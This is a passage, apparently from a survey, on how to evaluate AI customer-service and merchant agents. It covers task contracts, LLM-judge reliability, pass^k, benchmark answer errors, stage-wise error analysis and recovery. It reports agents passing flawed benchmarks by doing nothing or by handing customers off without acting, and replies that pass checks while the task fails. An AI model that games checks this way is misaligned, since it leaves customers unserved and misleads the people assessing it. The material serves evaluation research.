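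Rule checks can find faults that the final records don't show, such as an agent returning the water bottle without the customer's confirmation. The first rules to write are those for steps that change records. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three models on τ-bench. One extra or missing change to the records, relative to the reference solution, lowered the odds of success by 55% to 96%, while one extra or missing lookup lowered them by 1% to 19%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since τ-bench compares records and lookups don't alter them.

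### Combining checks in a task contract

A tester can apply several methods to the same conversation and require all of them to pass, as Meituan does. CRM-Agent-Bench, the Salesforce benchmark, has a separate contract for each task, which draws on six kinds of check. For the lamp, a contract might look like this:

| Check | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected action | A refund goes through | Pass |
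| Arguments | The refund call contains the lamp's order number | Fail |
| Order of actions | The agent looks up the delivery before paying | Pass |
| Response | The reply gives the amount and says where the money went | Pass |
| Target state | The lamp order shows one refund of $38 | Fail |
| Forbidden actions, arguments or changes | No other order changes | Fail |

The task author includes only the checks that matter for the task. An LLM judge assesses the response, but it is given only the customer's instructions and the agent's visible replies. Its verdict can't override the other checks. A forbidden call counts as a violation even if the tool rejects it.

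Banerjee and colleagues show why a test of an agent's actions should also check the resulting records. In one run, an agent put the same $15.50 purchase through twice. It made the right call in the right order, and its reply was acceptable. The only check that failed was on the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155.

Agents fairly often give a response that passes its check but still fail the task's contract. The contracts of 402 tasks include a check on the response, and the researchers ran 16 systems once on each of these tasks. In 650 of those 6,432 runs, or about 10%, the response passed but the contract failed.

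In the version of the paper dated December 2, 2026, the systems completed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the full 555-task set. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano tied for last. The top eight systems scored within 2.88 points of each other. With one run per task, the 95% interval around the leader's score is about three points either way, so the order of those eight means little.

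Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas, with an average score of 56.35% on 125 tasks. Muse Glimmer 30B scored highest there, at 68.00%, but ranked 12th overall, so a company choosing a support agent by overall score would have passed over it.

On tasks whose contracts forbid particular actions or changes, systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs but fulfilled the whole contract in only 66.8%. Counting only violations would therefore overrate agents that commit none but don't finish the task.

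A contract can score an agent wrongly if its author lists too few requirements or too many. If the author forgets to protect the kettle order, an agent can refund both orders and pass. An unnecessary rule about the sequence of steps may fail an agent that reached the right result by another permitted route.

### How often a judge agrees with the records

Checking an agent's final records requires someone to have written the expected ones, so companies often have an LLM judge read live conversations instead. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested how well a judge can replace this check. Two OpenAI models each attempted 90 airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench with simulated customers, three times in each of four set-ups, for a total of 2,160 conversations. The benchmark scored each conversation by its final records and required actions. GPT-4.1 mini then judged each transcript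 twice, without seeing the expected records or the policy.

Across all 2,160 conversations, the judge repeated its own verdict in 98.2% but agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2%. It was consistent largely because it passed nearly every conversation, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. Passing every conversation would have produced 53.4% agreement with the benchmark.

Percentage agreement hides this, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

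κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a case. Suppose two judges read 100 refund conversations:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 40 | 20 |
| **Judge A fails** | 10 | 30 |

Judges A and B agree on 70 of 100 conversations, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. Judge A passes 60% and judge B passes 50%. By chance, both would pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and both would fail 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

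The same calculation on Im's published counts gives a kappa of about 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark, so they agree barely more than chance would predict. The judge failed only 95 conversations, but those were still worth reading, since the benchmark had also failed 78 of them.

The benchmark's scores could be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand without seeing any scorer's verdict. They assessed whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change or not change the records. After an adjustment for how Im had sampled the conversations, the benchmark agreed with the human labels on whether the task was handled correctly in 81.8% of cases, and the judge agreed in 58.4%.

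In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a change that it should not have made at all, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy protects. Im compared several judges, now with complete transcripts, and a simple rule that asks only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred:

| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
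| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| The benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The rule's perfect result is weak evidence of its value, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if an unexpected change had occurred, which is exactly what the rule detects. In a broader, more informative count, the annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing records. The benchmark caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the rule caught 24. In 25 of the 29 that the rule missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would also pass the kettle refund, because a refund was due and one was made.

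Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a change is due. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. For missing parcels, the type isn't enough because the answer changes when the 48 hours run out, so the company would need a program that works out the answer from the order record.

Giving the strongest judge the policy made it strict but no more accurate. Part of its excess strictness may come from using a different standard than the annotators. They counted a conversation as compliant if it ended in a permitted state, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge that applied every line of the policy could have failed some of those conversations for the mistake.

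People also find policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on it in 74.2% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.306. A scorer that marked every conversation compliant would have matched their final labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the scorers tested did better.

A judge can also fail because its input lacks the relevant fact. In some of Im's set-ups, a model checked each planned change before the agent made it. It rejected one legitimate order change five times because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The status began at character 950 of the order record, and the software had cut the record off at character 800.

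### What changes with the choice of judge

Laskar and colleagues had five models judge the same conversations in the Dialpad study, 500 for each of 17 agents. A conversation passed if it reached a suitable end, scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow and for respecting its limits, contained no invented action and broke no automatic rule. These are the pass rates for three of the agents:

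| Judge | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 36.6% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 50.2% | 34.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.6% | 41.4% | 35.6% |

GPT-5.4 ranked first under all five judges, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge. With 500 conversations, sampling error is only about four points either way. A company with a release threshold of 50% would approve this agent under two of the judges and reject it under the other three.

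When agents' scores are closer, their order can depend on the judge. Three judges ranked GPT-5.4-nano above GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 ranked GPT-5 higher. The pass rate GPT-5 gave its own conversations was 9.6 points higher than the rate GPT-5.5 gave them, although the two judges differed by less than six points on every other agent. This fits the leniency towards a model's own family that *Play Favorites* found, but one agent's results can't establish it.

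Across the ten pairs of judges, kappa averaged 0.524. Much of the disagreement may come from some judges being stricter than others, rather than from different opinions about which conversations are better. Suppose Gemma-4-31B had passed every GPT-5.4 conversation that GPT-5.5 passed, plus some more. Their rankings would be compatible, but their kappa could not exceed 0.53 because their pass rates differ by 24.8 points. If strictness is the main difference, a team can use one judge for all its comparisons and treat the pass rate as a relative measure. The team would still need human labels on a sample of conversations to find out which threshold is right. The digital bank Nubank, for example, calibrates its judges.

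Laskar and colleagues also used a program to check that the agent in each conversation had called every required tool, recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B passed these checks in 86.8% of conversations, but the judges passed it in only 10.8% on average. The program doesn't check what the agent said or whether it followed the procedure, so its pass rate is an upper limit. Ministral-8B also had a higher pass rate on the program's checks than Qwen3.5-9B (79.8%), although every judge ranked Qwen3.5-9B higher.

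Letting a model write the criteria adds another source of variation. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of general tool use, 23 times with the same agent. In each run, a model writes new criteria for each task and a judge applies them. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour varied too, so the criteria and the judge account for only part of the spread. Rescoring a fixed set of transcripts several times would show how much of the spread comes from scoring.

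### Repeating each task

Even with a perfect scorer, one successful attempt shows only that an agent can do a task, but customers need it to succeed every time. Pass^k measures the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, extending ECom-Bench's pass^3 to any number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ.

The tester doesn't know *p*, only that the agent succeeded *c* times in *n* trials. Using *c*/*n* in place of *p* gives too high an estimate on average for any *k* above 1, because raising to a power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones. A better method is to count groups of trials. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials, and C(*c*, *k*) of those groups contain only successes, so

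pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The probability that a given group contains only successes is *p*ᵏ, so this estimate is correct on average. The benchmark's score is the mean of the estimates for its tasks, and *k* cannot be larger than *n*.

Suppose an agent settles the lamp case correctly in 6 of 8 trials. For *k* = 1, the estimate is 6/8, or 0.75. For *k* = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four trials and 15 contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. The shortcut would give 0.75⁴, or 0.32.

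Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average. Suppose agent A always completes the same three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 75% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both average 75%, but pass^4 is 75% for A and 32% for B. The shop can find the tasks that A fails and send them to staff, but it can't do this with B, which might fail any task.

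Microsoft's ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 conversations per model. Programs check the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. On 30 tasks, the scoring also covers required properties of the final reply. The researchers removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, so an agent can take any permitted route to the right records.

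| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on average success but by 30 points on the share of tasks completed in all 20 runs. Opus 5 behaves somewhat like agent A. It completed 241 tasks every time and averaged 36% on the other 266. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its overall average of 66.5% would have produced 20 successes out of 20 on only about 0.03% of them.

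Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, a measure known as pass@20. This figure is useful to developers because it shows that the model can find solutions that training might make routine. It is less useful to a shop, which can't serve a customer 20 times and keep the best result.

Li and colleagues also sorted the failures by their most visible sign. On average across 14 models, 79.9% involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. Another 10.3% involved a change that went through but was wrong, like the refund on the kettle. These wrong changes made up 2.0% of failures for Claude Opus 5 and 27.8% for the older o3-pro. Each failure has only one label, so a wrong change that followed a failed lookup may be counted in the first group.

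CRM-Agent-Bench repeated each task fewer times, but its failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% over three rounds and completed 78.20% of the tasks in all three. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 62.6% in all three. The agent may fail some tasks every time because it can't do them, and others because the reference answer is wrong.

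### Errors in the reference answers

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found scoring flaws in seven and task flaws in seven. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing but return empty replies succeeded 38% of the time, ahead of one built on GPT-4o at 35%. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome leaves the records unchanged. An agent that never reads the request therefore passes, as does one that looks up the ticket and explains the refusal. Benchmark builders can prevent this by also requiring the lookup or the explanation, and can report the do-nothing agent's score alongside the others.

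Other reference answers were wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench and estimated that errors capped the possible score at about 70% for airline tasks and 92% for shop tasks. In one shop task, the reference solution exchanged an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In one airline task, the reference solution gave a customer $150 for a delay without first making the change or cancellation that the policy requires.

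The benchmark also marked valid solutions wrong. One passenger could book with no checked bags or with three free ones. Both choices complied with the policy and the instructions, but the reference answer accepted only the booking without bags. Many instructions were also vague, including 31 of the 50 airline instructions. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when she had two on file and the benchmark accepted only one.

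The team corrected the answers, clarified the instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The corrections changed which model came first on the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first of the three models after the team changed the tasks' answers and instructions. A buyer who relied on the original tasks would therefore have ranked the strongest of the three last. Because the team changed answers and instructions together, the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

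Princeton's HAL leaderboard team removed the 24 faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them, leaving 26 in the cleaned set on its *Benchmark* page. This avoids arguments about how to correct the tasks, but with so few left, a score of 70% on one run has a 95% confidence interval of about 18 percentage points either way.

Errors survived into the next version of the benchmark. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 112 τ²-bench conversations by one agent, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11. Eight were good solutions that the benchmark had failed, and three were failures that it had passed. In one of the eight, the customer was cancelling two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708. It had also made all the right changes, but it failed because the scoring program was looking for "1628", a total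 that included the flights she was cancelling. (The paper files this case under retail, although it concerns flights.)

In one of the three false passes, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred her to a human without starting either return. The agent passed because the records were unchanged, which matched the reference. Correcting all 11 verdicts would raise the agent's score by only about 4.5 points, because the false passes and false failures partly cancel. They would not cancel when comparing a careful agent with one that hands off too readily.

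τ³-Bench includes more than 75 corrections, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks. Sierra says many of them came from users. A score on any τ-bench task therefore needs to be reported with the benchmark version.

A builder can look for such errors before release. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting odd results in trial runs, such as an easy task that every agent fails. Repeated attempts make these results easier to spot. If several strong agents all score 0 out of 20 on a task, someone should work through it by hand before concluding that the agents are at fault. The same person should also read some of the passes, since an agent that passes by doing nothing produces no visible error.

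## Working out whether stage scores predict a finished job

EComStage tests each stage on separate items, so its scores don't capture errors that spread from one stage to the next, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In a real conversation, an agent handling a refund request for a missing lamp might open the customer's kettle order by mistake, find a photo of the kettle on the doorstep, and refuse the refund. Its planning and reply would both have been correct if the request had been about the kettle.

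### The chance of finishing a job

For a job that passes once through each stage, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(perceive) × P(plan | perceive) × P(act | perceive, plan) + P(rescued)

The vertical bar means "given". P(plan | perceive) is the share of correctly understood cases that the agent also plans correctly, and P(act | perceive, plan) is the share of correctly understood and planned cases that it also carries out correctly. P(rescued) is the share of all jobs that end well despite a mistake along the way, for example because the customer pointed it out. The formula assumes that a job succeeds whenever all three stages go right.

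EComStage's scores don't give the values of these terms. Its planning score comes from a separate test and is the share of correct plans across all of that test's cases, including those the model would have misunderstood in a live conversation. If the same vague messages make both understanding and planning hard, the model will plan better on the cases it understands than its planning score suggests, because those cases are easier. If its planning errors instead fall on clear messages about unusual rules, it will plan worse on those cases than the score suggests. The test also can't measure rescues, because it is static and ends with the model's answer.

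GPT-4o scored 90.07% on Intent Recognition, 85.98% on Scenario Route and 79.47% on Solution Decision. If these were the three stages of the same jobs, and errors at one stage were unrelated to errors at the others, GPT-4o would get all three right in 61.5% of jobs (0.9007 × 0.8598 × 0.7947).

The scores don't show that the errors are unrelated. In 1,000 jobs, GPT-4o would make roughly 100 perception errors, 140 planning errors and 205 action errors. If each error fell on a different job, about 445 jobs would fail and 55.5% would succeed. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, only 205 would fail and 79.5% would succeed. The three scores are compatible with any success rate in that range. Recovery widens the range. If errors were unrelated, 61.5% of jobs would succeed, and an agent that rescued a third of its failed jobs would raise that to 74.4%.

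The choice between an average and a product can also reverse a ranking:

| Model | Average of the seven tasks | Product of the three scores | Possible range without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.21 | 59.7% | 53.6% to 74.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 83.63 | 67.0% | 62.9% to 82.3% |

A strong score can make up for a weak one in an average, but not in a chain of stages. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 74.74% on Solution Decision, so in a chain it would fail about a quarter of the jobs that reach that stage. But the two ranges overlap, so the scores don't show which model would finish more jobs.

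These percentages don't estimate how the models would do in actual use, because no job in the data includes all three tasks. The arithmetic only illustrates how little one can infer about a whole job from separate scores.

### Modules and whole systems before language-model agents

Builders of earlier dialogue systems could test this directly, because their systems had separate modules. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, assembled 16 systems that helped people find restaurants, trains and tourist attractions. Each system talked to a simulated user about 1,000 fixed goals and had 20 turns to meet each one. The researchers also scored the modules on their own. In each row below, the two systems differ only in the module named:

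| Module | Score on its own | Success of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: BERT or MILU | 86.2 or 83.3 | 80.9% or 77.6% |
| Tracking the user's requirements: TRADE or SUMBT | 48.6 or 46.7 | 22.4% or 27.8% |
| Writing the reply: SCLSTM or stored sentences | 51.6 or 33.1 | 43.0% or 80.9% |

The understanding module with the higher score produced the better system, but in the other two comparisons the higher-scoring component produced the worse one. SCLSTM wrote sentences much closer to the reference wording, yet the system that used it succeeded about half as often as one that picked stored sentences. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that leaving out or repeating a detail matters more than wording. They suspect that errors in the reference answers explain the tracker result.

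They also give a more general reason for such reversals. A module tested on its own usually receives correct output from the modules before it, but in a conversation it receives their actual output, including any errors. In one of their examples, a system missed the price range the user had given, and the conversation then got stuck with the user repeatedly asking for a postcode.

A module can also be accurate and still omit information that the next module needs. Four of the trackers recorded the user's requirements, such as a time or a price, but not the action the user wanted, such as confirming a booking. With a hand-written decision rule, systems built on these trackers succeeded in 17% to 28% of conversations, against 81% for the best system that kept this information. Testing the trackers alone would not have revealed the problem, because the missing information was not part of their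 expected output. A shop today could have the same problem if one program passes the order number to another but not the fact that the customer has already asked her neighbours.

Takanobu and colleagues then had 100 people try each of five systems. The system that did best with the simulated user also did best with people, although its success rate fell to 62%.

### Running the stages on the same case

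To measure the conditional terms, a tester can run each case from start to finish, pass the agent's own output from stage to stage, and mark every stage against a reference. Suppose a shop does this for 200 missing parcels (the figures are invented):

| Result | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right order and its status | 180 | 180/200 = 90% |
| Then chose the right procedure | 162 | 162/180 = 90% |
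| Then carried it out correctly | 146 | 146/162 = 90% |
| Made a mistake but still ended correctly | 12 | 12/200 = 6% |
| Finished | 158 | 158/200 = 79% |

The chain gives 73%, and rescues add the other 6 points. The agent went wrong in 54 cases and rescued 12 of them (22%). Because an agent returns to the same stage several times, the tester needs a rule for scoring each stage. A simple rule is to score the first decision at each stage and count any later correction as a rescue.

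The size of the rescue term depends on how strictly runs are marked. *STAGE* (2026) tested agents on a bank's procedure for disputed card payments. On the longest procedures, ordinary agents reached the correct outcome without attempting anything forbidden in 71.9% to 77.2% of runs, depending on the model. But none of those runs contained every required operation in an acceptable order. Under that standard, no run passes every stage, so every finished job counts as a rescue. A bank that must document its checks would count these runs as failures, though a shop that cares only about the refund might accept them.

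### Replacing one stage's output

Another method is to give the agent the correct output of one stage and let it continue. The rise in the success rate shows how much that stage's errors had lowered it. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of missing-parcel jobs alone, 68% when the tester supplies the right order, and 85% when the tester also supplies the right procedure. Perception errors then account for 8 points of the 40-point shortfall, planning errors for 17, and action errors for the remaining 15. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses a similar series of substitutions, in which the losses add up to the agent's total error.

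Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe the experiment in which Sierra gave agents the exact documents they needed in its simulated bank. The benefit varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Searching for documents itself | Correct documents supplied | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 11.3 |
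| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 17.5 |

GPT-5.2 goes from first to last of the five. With only 97 tasks, many of the differences within a column could be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence of the models' exact order. It is better evidence that different models can do best when a test supplies the documents, as EComStage's RAG-QA does, than when it covers the whole job.

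The failed runs contain mistakes that no test of a single decision would catch. One customer wanted to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order matters. Many agents handled the requests in the order she mentioned them. Shi and colleagues attribute about 5% of failures to such mistakes.

A tester can also remove the customer, as Barres and colleagues did with the telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench. The agent normally has to guide the customer through changes on her own phone, but in one version it received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. Success rose by 18 points from 34% for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points from 42% for o4-mini. Guiding a person was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but each model still failed at least a third of the tasks when it worked alone. The gain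 shrank from 30–40 points to under 20 as tasks required more actions.

One pitfall of replacement is that supplying correct material can make an agent worse. Barres and colleagues gave agents the full list of correct tool calls. When the policy also contained a detailed workflow, both models did worse with the list than without it. They suspect that the two sets of instructions confused the agents. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* assumes that no step of its ladder lowers accuracy, and reports a clear fall as an anomaly instead of a stage error.

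The supplied material is also cleaner than what the agent would find itself. When Shi and colleagues put only the needed documents in the prompt, the best models completed about 33% of tasks, but the same models completed about 12% when the prompt held the bank's entire document collection, which included every document needed. The gain from a perfect stage is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what better search would achieve.

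Errors can also overlap. If an agent has the wrong order and would have chosen the wrong procedure anyway, the job still fails when only one mistake is corrected. *LUMINA* (2026) handles this by switching help with planning and help with tracking the current state on and off independently. A shop can do the same by correcting the order alone, the procedure alone, and then both together.

### What happens after a mistake

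Measuring rescues requires a test that starts from a mistake. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows. They stopped each run at a result that later steps depend on, such as a shopper's main interest, and prepared three versions of the history, with either the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or an open failure such as an error message. Ten models then continued from 167 such points. All the models started from the same histories, so differences between them come from what they did next.

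When agents received a wrong value with no warning, they succeeded about half as often as with the correct value, and they found this harder to handle than an open failure. Many agents didn't notice the error. Others noticed but didn't fetch the value again, or fetched the right one and failed to carry it through to the answer. Adding a small checking program made agents notice and refetch more often, but final success improved only a little.

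The formula needs this kind of figure. Suppose an agent finishes 80% of jobs when it has the right order and, in line with that result, 40% when it has the wrong one. If it picks the wrong order in 10% of cases, it finishes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of jobs. However, the planted values came from tools, and an agent may respond differently to its own misreading.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) used mistakes that agents had made themselves, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The phone company's system confirms that change as a success, so nothing alerts the agent. The researchers restored the records to their state just after each of 129 such errors and had 12 models continue from there. Each model tried to recover with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of the error, and with a repair plan.

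GPT-6.1-sol did best, fully recovering from 16% of its errors without help and 27% with a plan. Across all the models, the share of errors corrected was about 2% without help. Neither the notice nor the location changed that, but the plan raised it to 11%. Some of the errors could not be fixed, which lowers all these rates. But even with a plan, the best model fully recovered from only 54% of 37 errors that had a known fix, which came from the service tasks and a test of tool calls.

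An agent can correct an error and still not finish the job. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors in the phone and banking tasks, but left the customer's request unfinished in all ten. Conversely, in a test of everyday apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own check left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) found a similar gap in office work. Among financial-model tasks in which an agent hit an error, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error at similar rates, 47% and 50%. But MiniMax finished only 9% of those tasks correctly, while Opus finished 45%.

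Other agents recover much more often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. They completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely, so these figures don't prove that recovery caused the success.

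The kind of error probably explains much of the difference from *SecondChance*. An agent that types an airport into the browser's address bar soon sees that the search form is still empty, but a roaming change or refund on the wrong account looks like success to the agent. Dokme and colleagues also set a higher standard. In their service tasks, an agent fully recovers only if it finishes the job and tells the customer about the mistake. A shop should therefore measure recovery separately for failed lookups and for wrong changes to records, and expect less recovery from the wrong changes.

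Agents can recover by asking again, as some of the cinema-booking systems learned to do. In *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol received a repair plan with instructions to explain the error and ask the customer before fixing it. It completed 13 recoveries in the phone and banking tasks, all after asking. But asking took time and wasn't always necessary. When GPT-6.1-sol received only the error's location, it completed 11 recoveries, ten of them without asking.

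Agents often guess when they should ask the customer. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures in the simulated bank to inefficient searches and unsupported assumptions. For example, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed she meant credit cards.

Recovery also depends on the harness. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) varied the text a tool returns when a call fails. Agents that had called the wrong tool recovered about 80% of the time regardless of the text. When they lacked a permission and the message gave only the cause, they gave up in at least 89% of trials. A message that named the login tool raised recovery to 53%, compared with 28% for a general request to re-authorise. A shop can therefore get more jobs finished by rewriting its error messages, without changing the model.

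### Finding the first wrong decision

A team that has transcripts of failed jobs can look for the decision that caused each failure, but researchers define that decision differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

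Suppose an agent selects the kettle order by mistake and refunds it three steps later, and nobody can reverse the refund. This is a perception error under the correction rule, because correcting the selection would have let the agent complete the job. It is an action error under the inevitability rule, because the agent could have noticed its mistake at any point before issuing the refund. A team that wants to improve the agent's understanding would use the correction rule. The inevitability rule is more useful for deciding where to add a safeguard, such as checking the order number before each refund.

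The visible symptom of an error can appear several steps after its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs, many of them by groups of agents, and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its symptom. In one collection of failures, misread results took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, while invented facts took five. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure, so correcting the earliest mistake might not have prevented it.

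Finding the decisive step automatically is difficult. The best method in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* identified it in only 8.77% of failures by hand-built agent systems. A later method, *DeFA* (2026), maps how errors depend on one another, then has a language model judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. In one example, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. *DeFA* identifies step 16 as the decisive error, as the human annotators did. The model's judgement is still a prediction, but a team with a simulated test can check it by restoring the records as they were at that step, substituting the correct decision and running the rest of the job several times.

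To estimate how often a stage goes wrong and how often the agent recovers, as the formula requires, a team must read successful jobs as well as failed ones. Dokme and colleagues searched both kinds of run for errors, since an agent can pass a task after a wrong action. *Aegis* (2025) labelled the first unsuccessful part of 142 failed runs and left out errors that the agent corrected itself. This is reasonable for finding causes, and Jiang and colleagues likewise inspect Meituan's live service for failures.

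### Agents that do not work in stages

Some would object that current agents have no separate stages to test. Duan and colleagues describe how agents usually alternate between reasoning and acting, revising their plan after each result. In their data, agents recovered from 725 errors, and in 172 of those cases they showed no visible sign of recognizing the error. Planning itself may not be a single ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that it is two distinct ones.

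There is good reason not to treat the product of the three stage scores as a forecast. The formula assumes that a job goes through perception, planning and action once, but a service conversation goes through them several times. A tester could extend the formula to cover every decision, but would then need the success rate for each decision given that the earlier ones succeeded, and the later rates would be based on fewer and fewer cases.

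Stage labels can still help with diagnosis, because they can describe decisions in a transcript without assuming how the model works inside. For example, a reader can check whether the refund call contains the lamp's order number without knowing how the agent arrived at it. Evaluators can also replace a stage's output even if the agent has no separate modules. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about twice as much as GPT-5.2 from having the correct documents, so a bank using Opus has more reason to improve its search.

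The labels also need to cover mistakes that happen between stages. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning, such as deciding to wait 48 hours and then paying the refund at once. Separate tests of planning and action could both miss this, because the agent may plan correctly when asked for a plan and act correctly when given one. A team can test any diagnosis by fixing the labelled mistake and rerunning the whole job. If the share of finished jobs doesn't rise, the mistake was real but wasn't what kept the jobs from being finished.

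## Testing a merchant's decisions over a simulated year

Each decision an agent makes in running a shop limits the ones that follow, whereas an agent that answers sellers' questions can usually start each conversation afresh. Suppose a shop has ¥2,000 in cash and sells a lamp for ¥60 that costs it ¥40. It pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders, but receives the customer's money more than a week later. If 60 orders come in during the first week, the shop runs out of cash after 50 and can't fill the other ten. The lamp was profitable and reasonably priced, but the agent didn't allow for the delay in payment.

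Even later, customers may return the lamps after the agent has listed more goods from the same supplier, and their bad reviews may reduce sales across the shop. A test has to keep one shop running long enough for the agent to face the effects of its own decisions, but EComStage's merchant-oriented tasks each end after a single answer.

### How MerchantBench simulates a shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a simulated online shop for 365 days. The catalogue contains 98,843 real products from 36,576 suppliers on 1688, Alibaba's Chinese wholesale marketplace, with each product's actual daily demand from June 2025 to May 2026. The agent starts with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, can list up to 50 products at a time, and gets a turn every 12 hours. It has 26 tools for tasks such as searching the catalogue, changing prices, checking cash, tracking orders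 and keeping notes. It can't see future demand or a product's risk of returns.

The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, the simulator buys the product at the supplier's current price and the supplier ships it. The expected number of orders for a product in a given hour is

λ = *D* × *w* × *r* × *ℓ* × (*p* / *p*ref)^(−ε)

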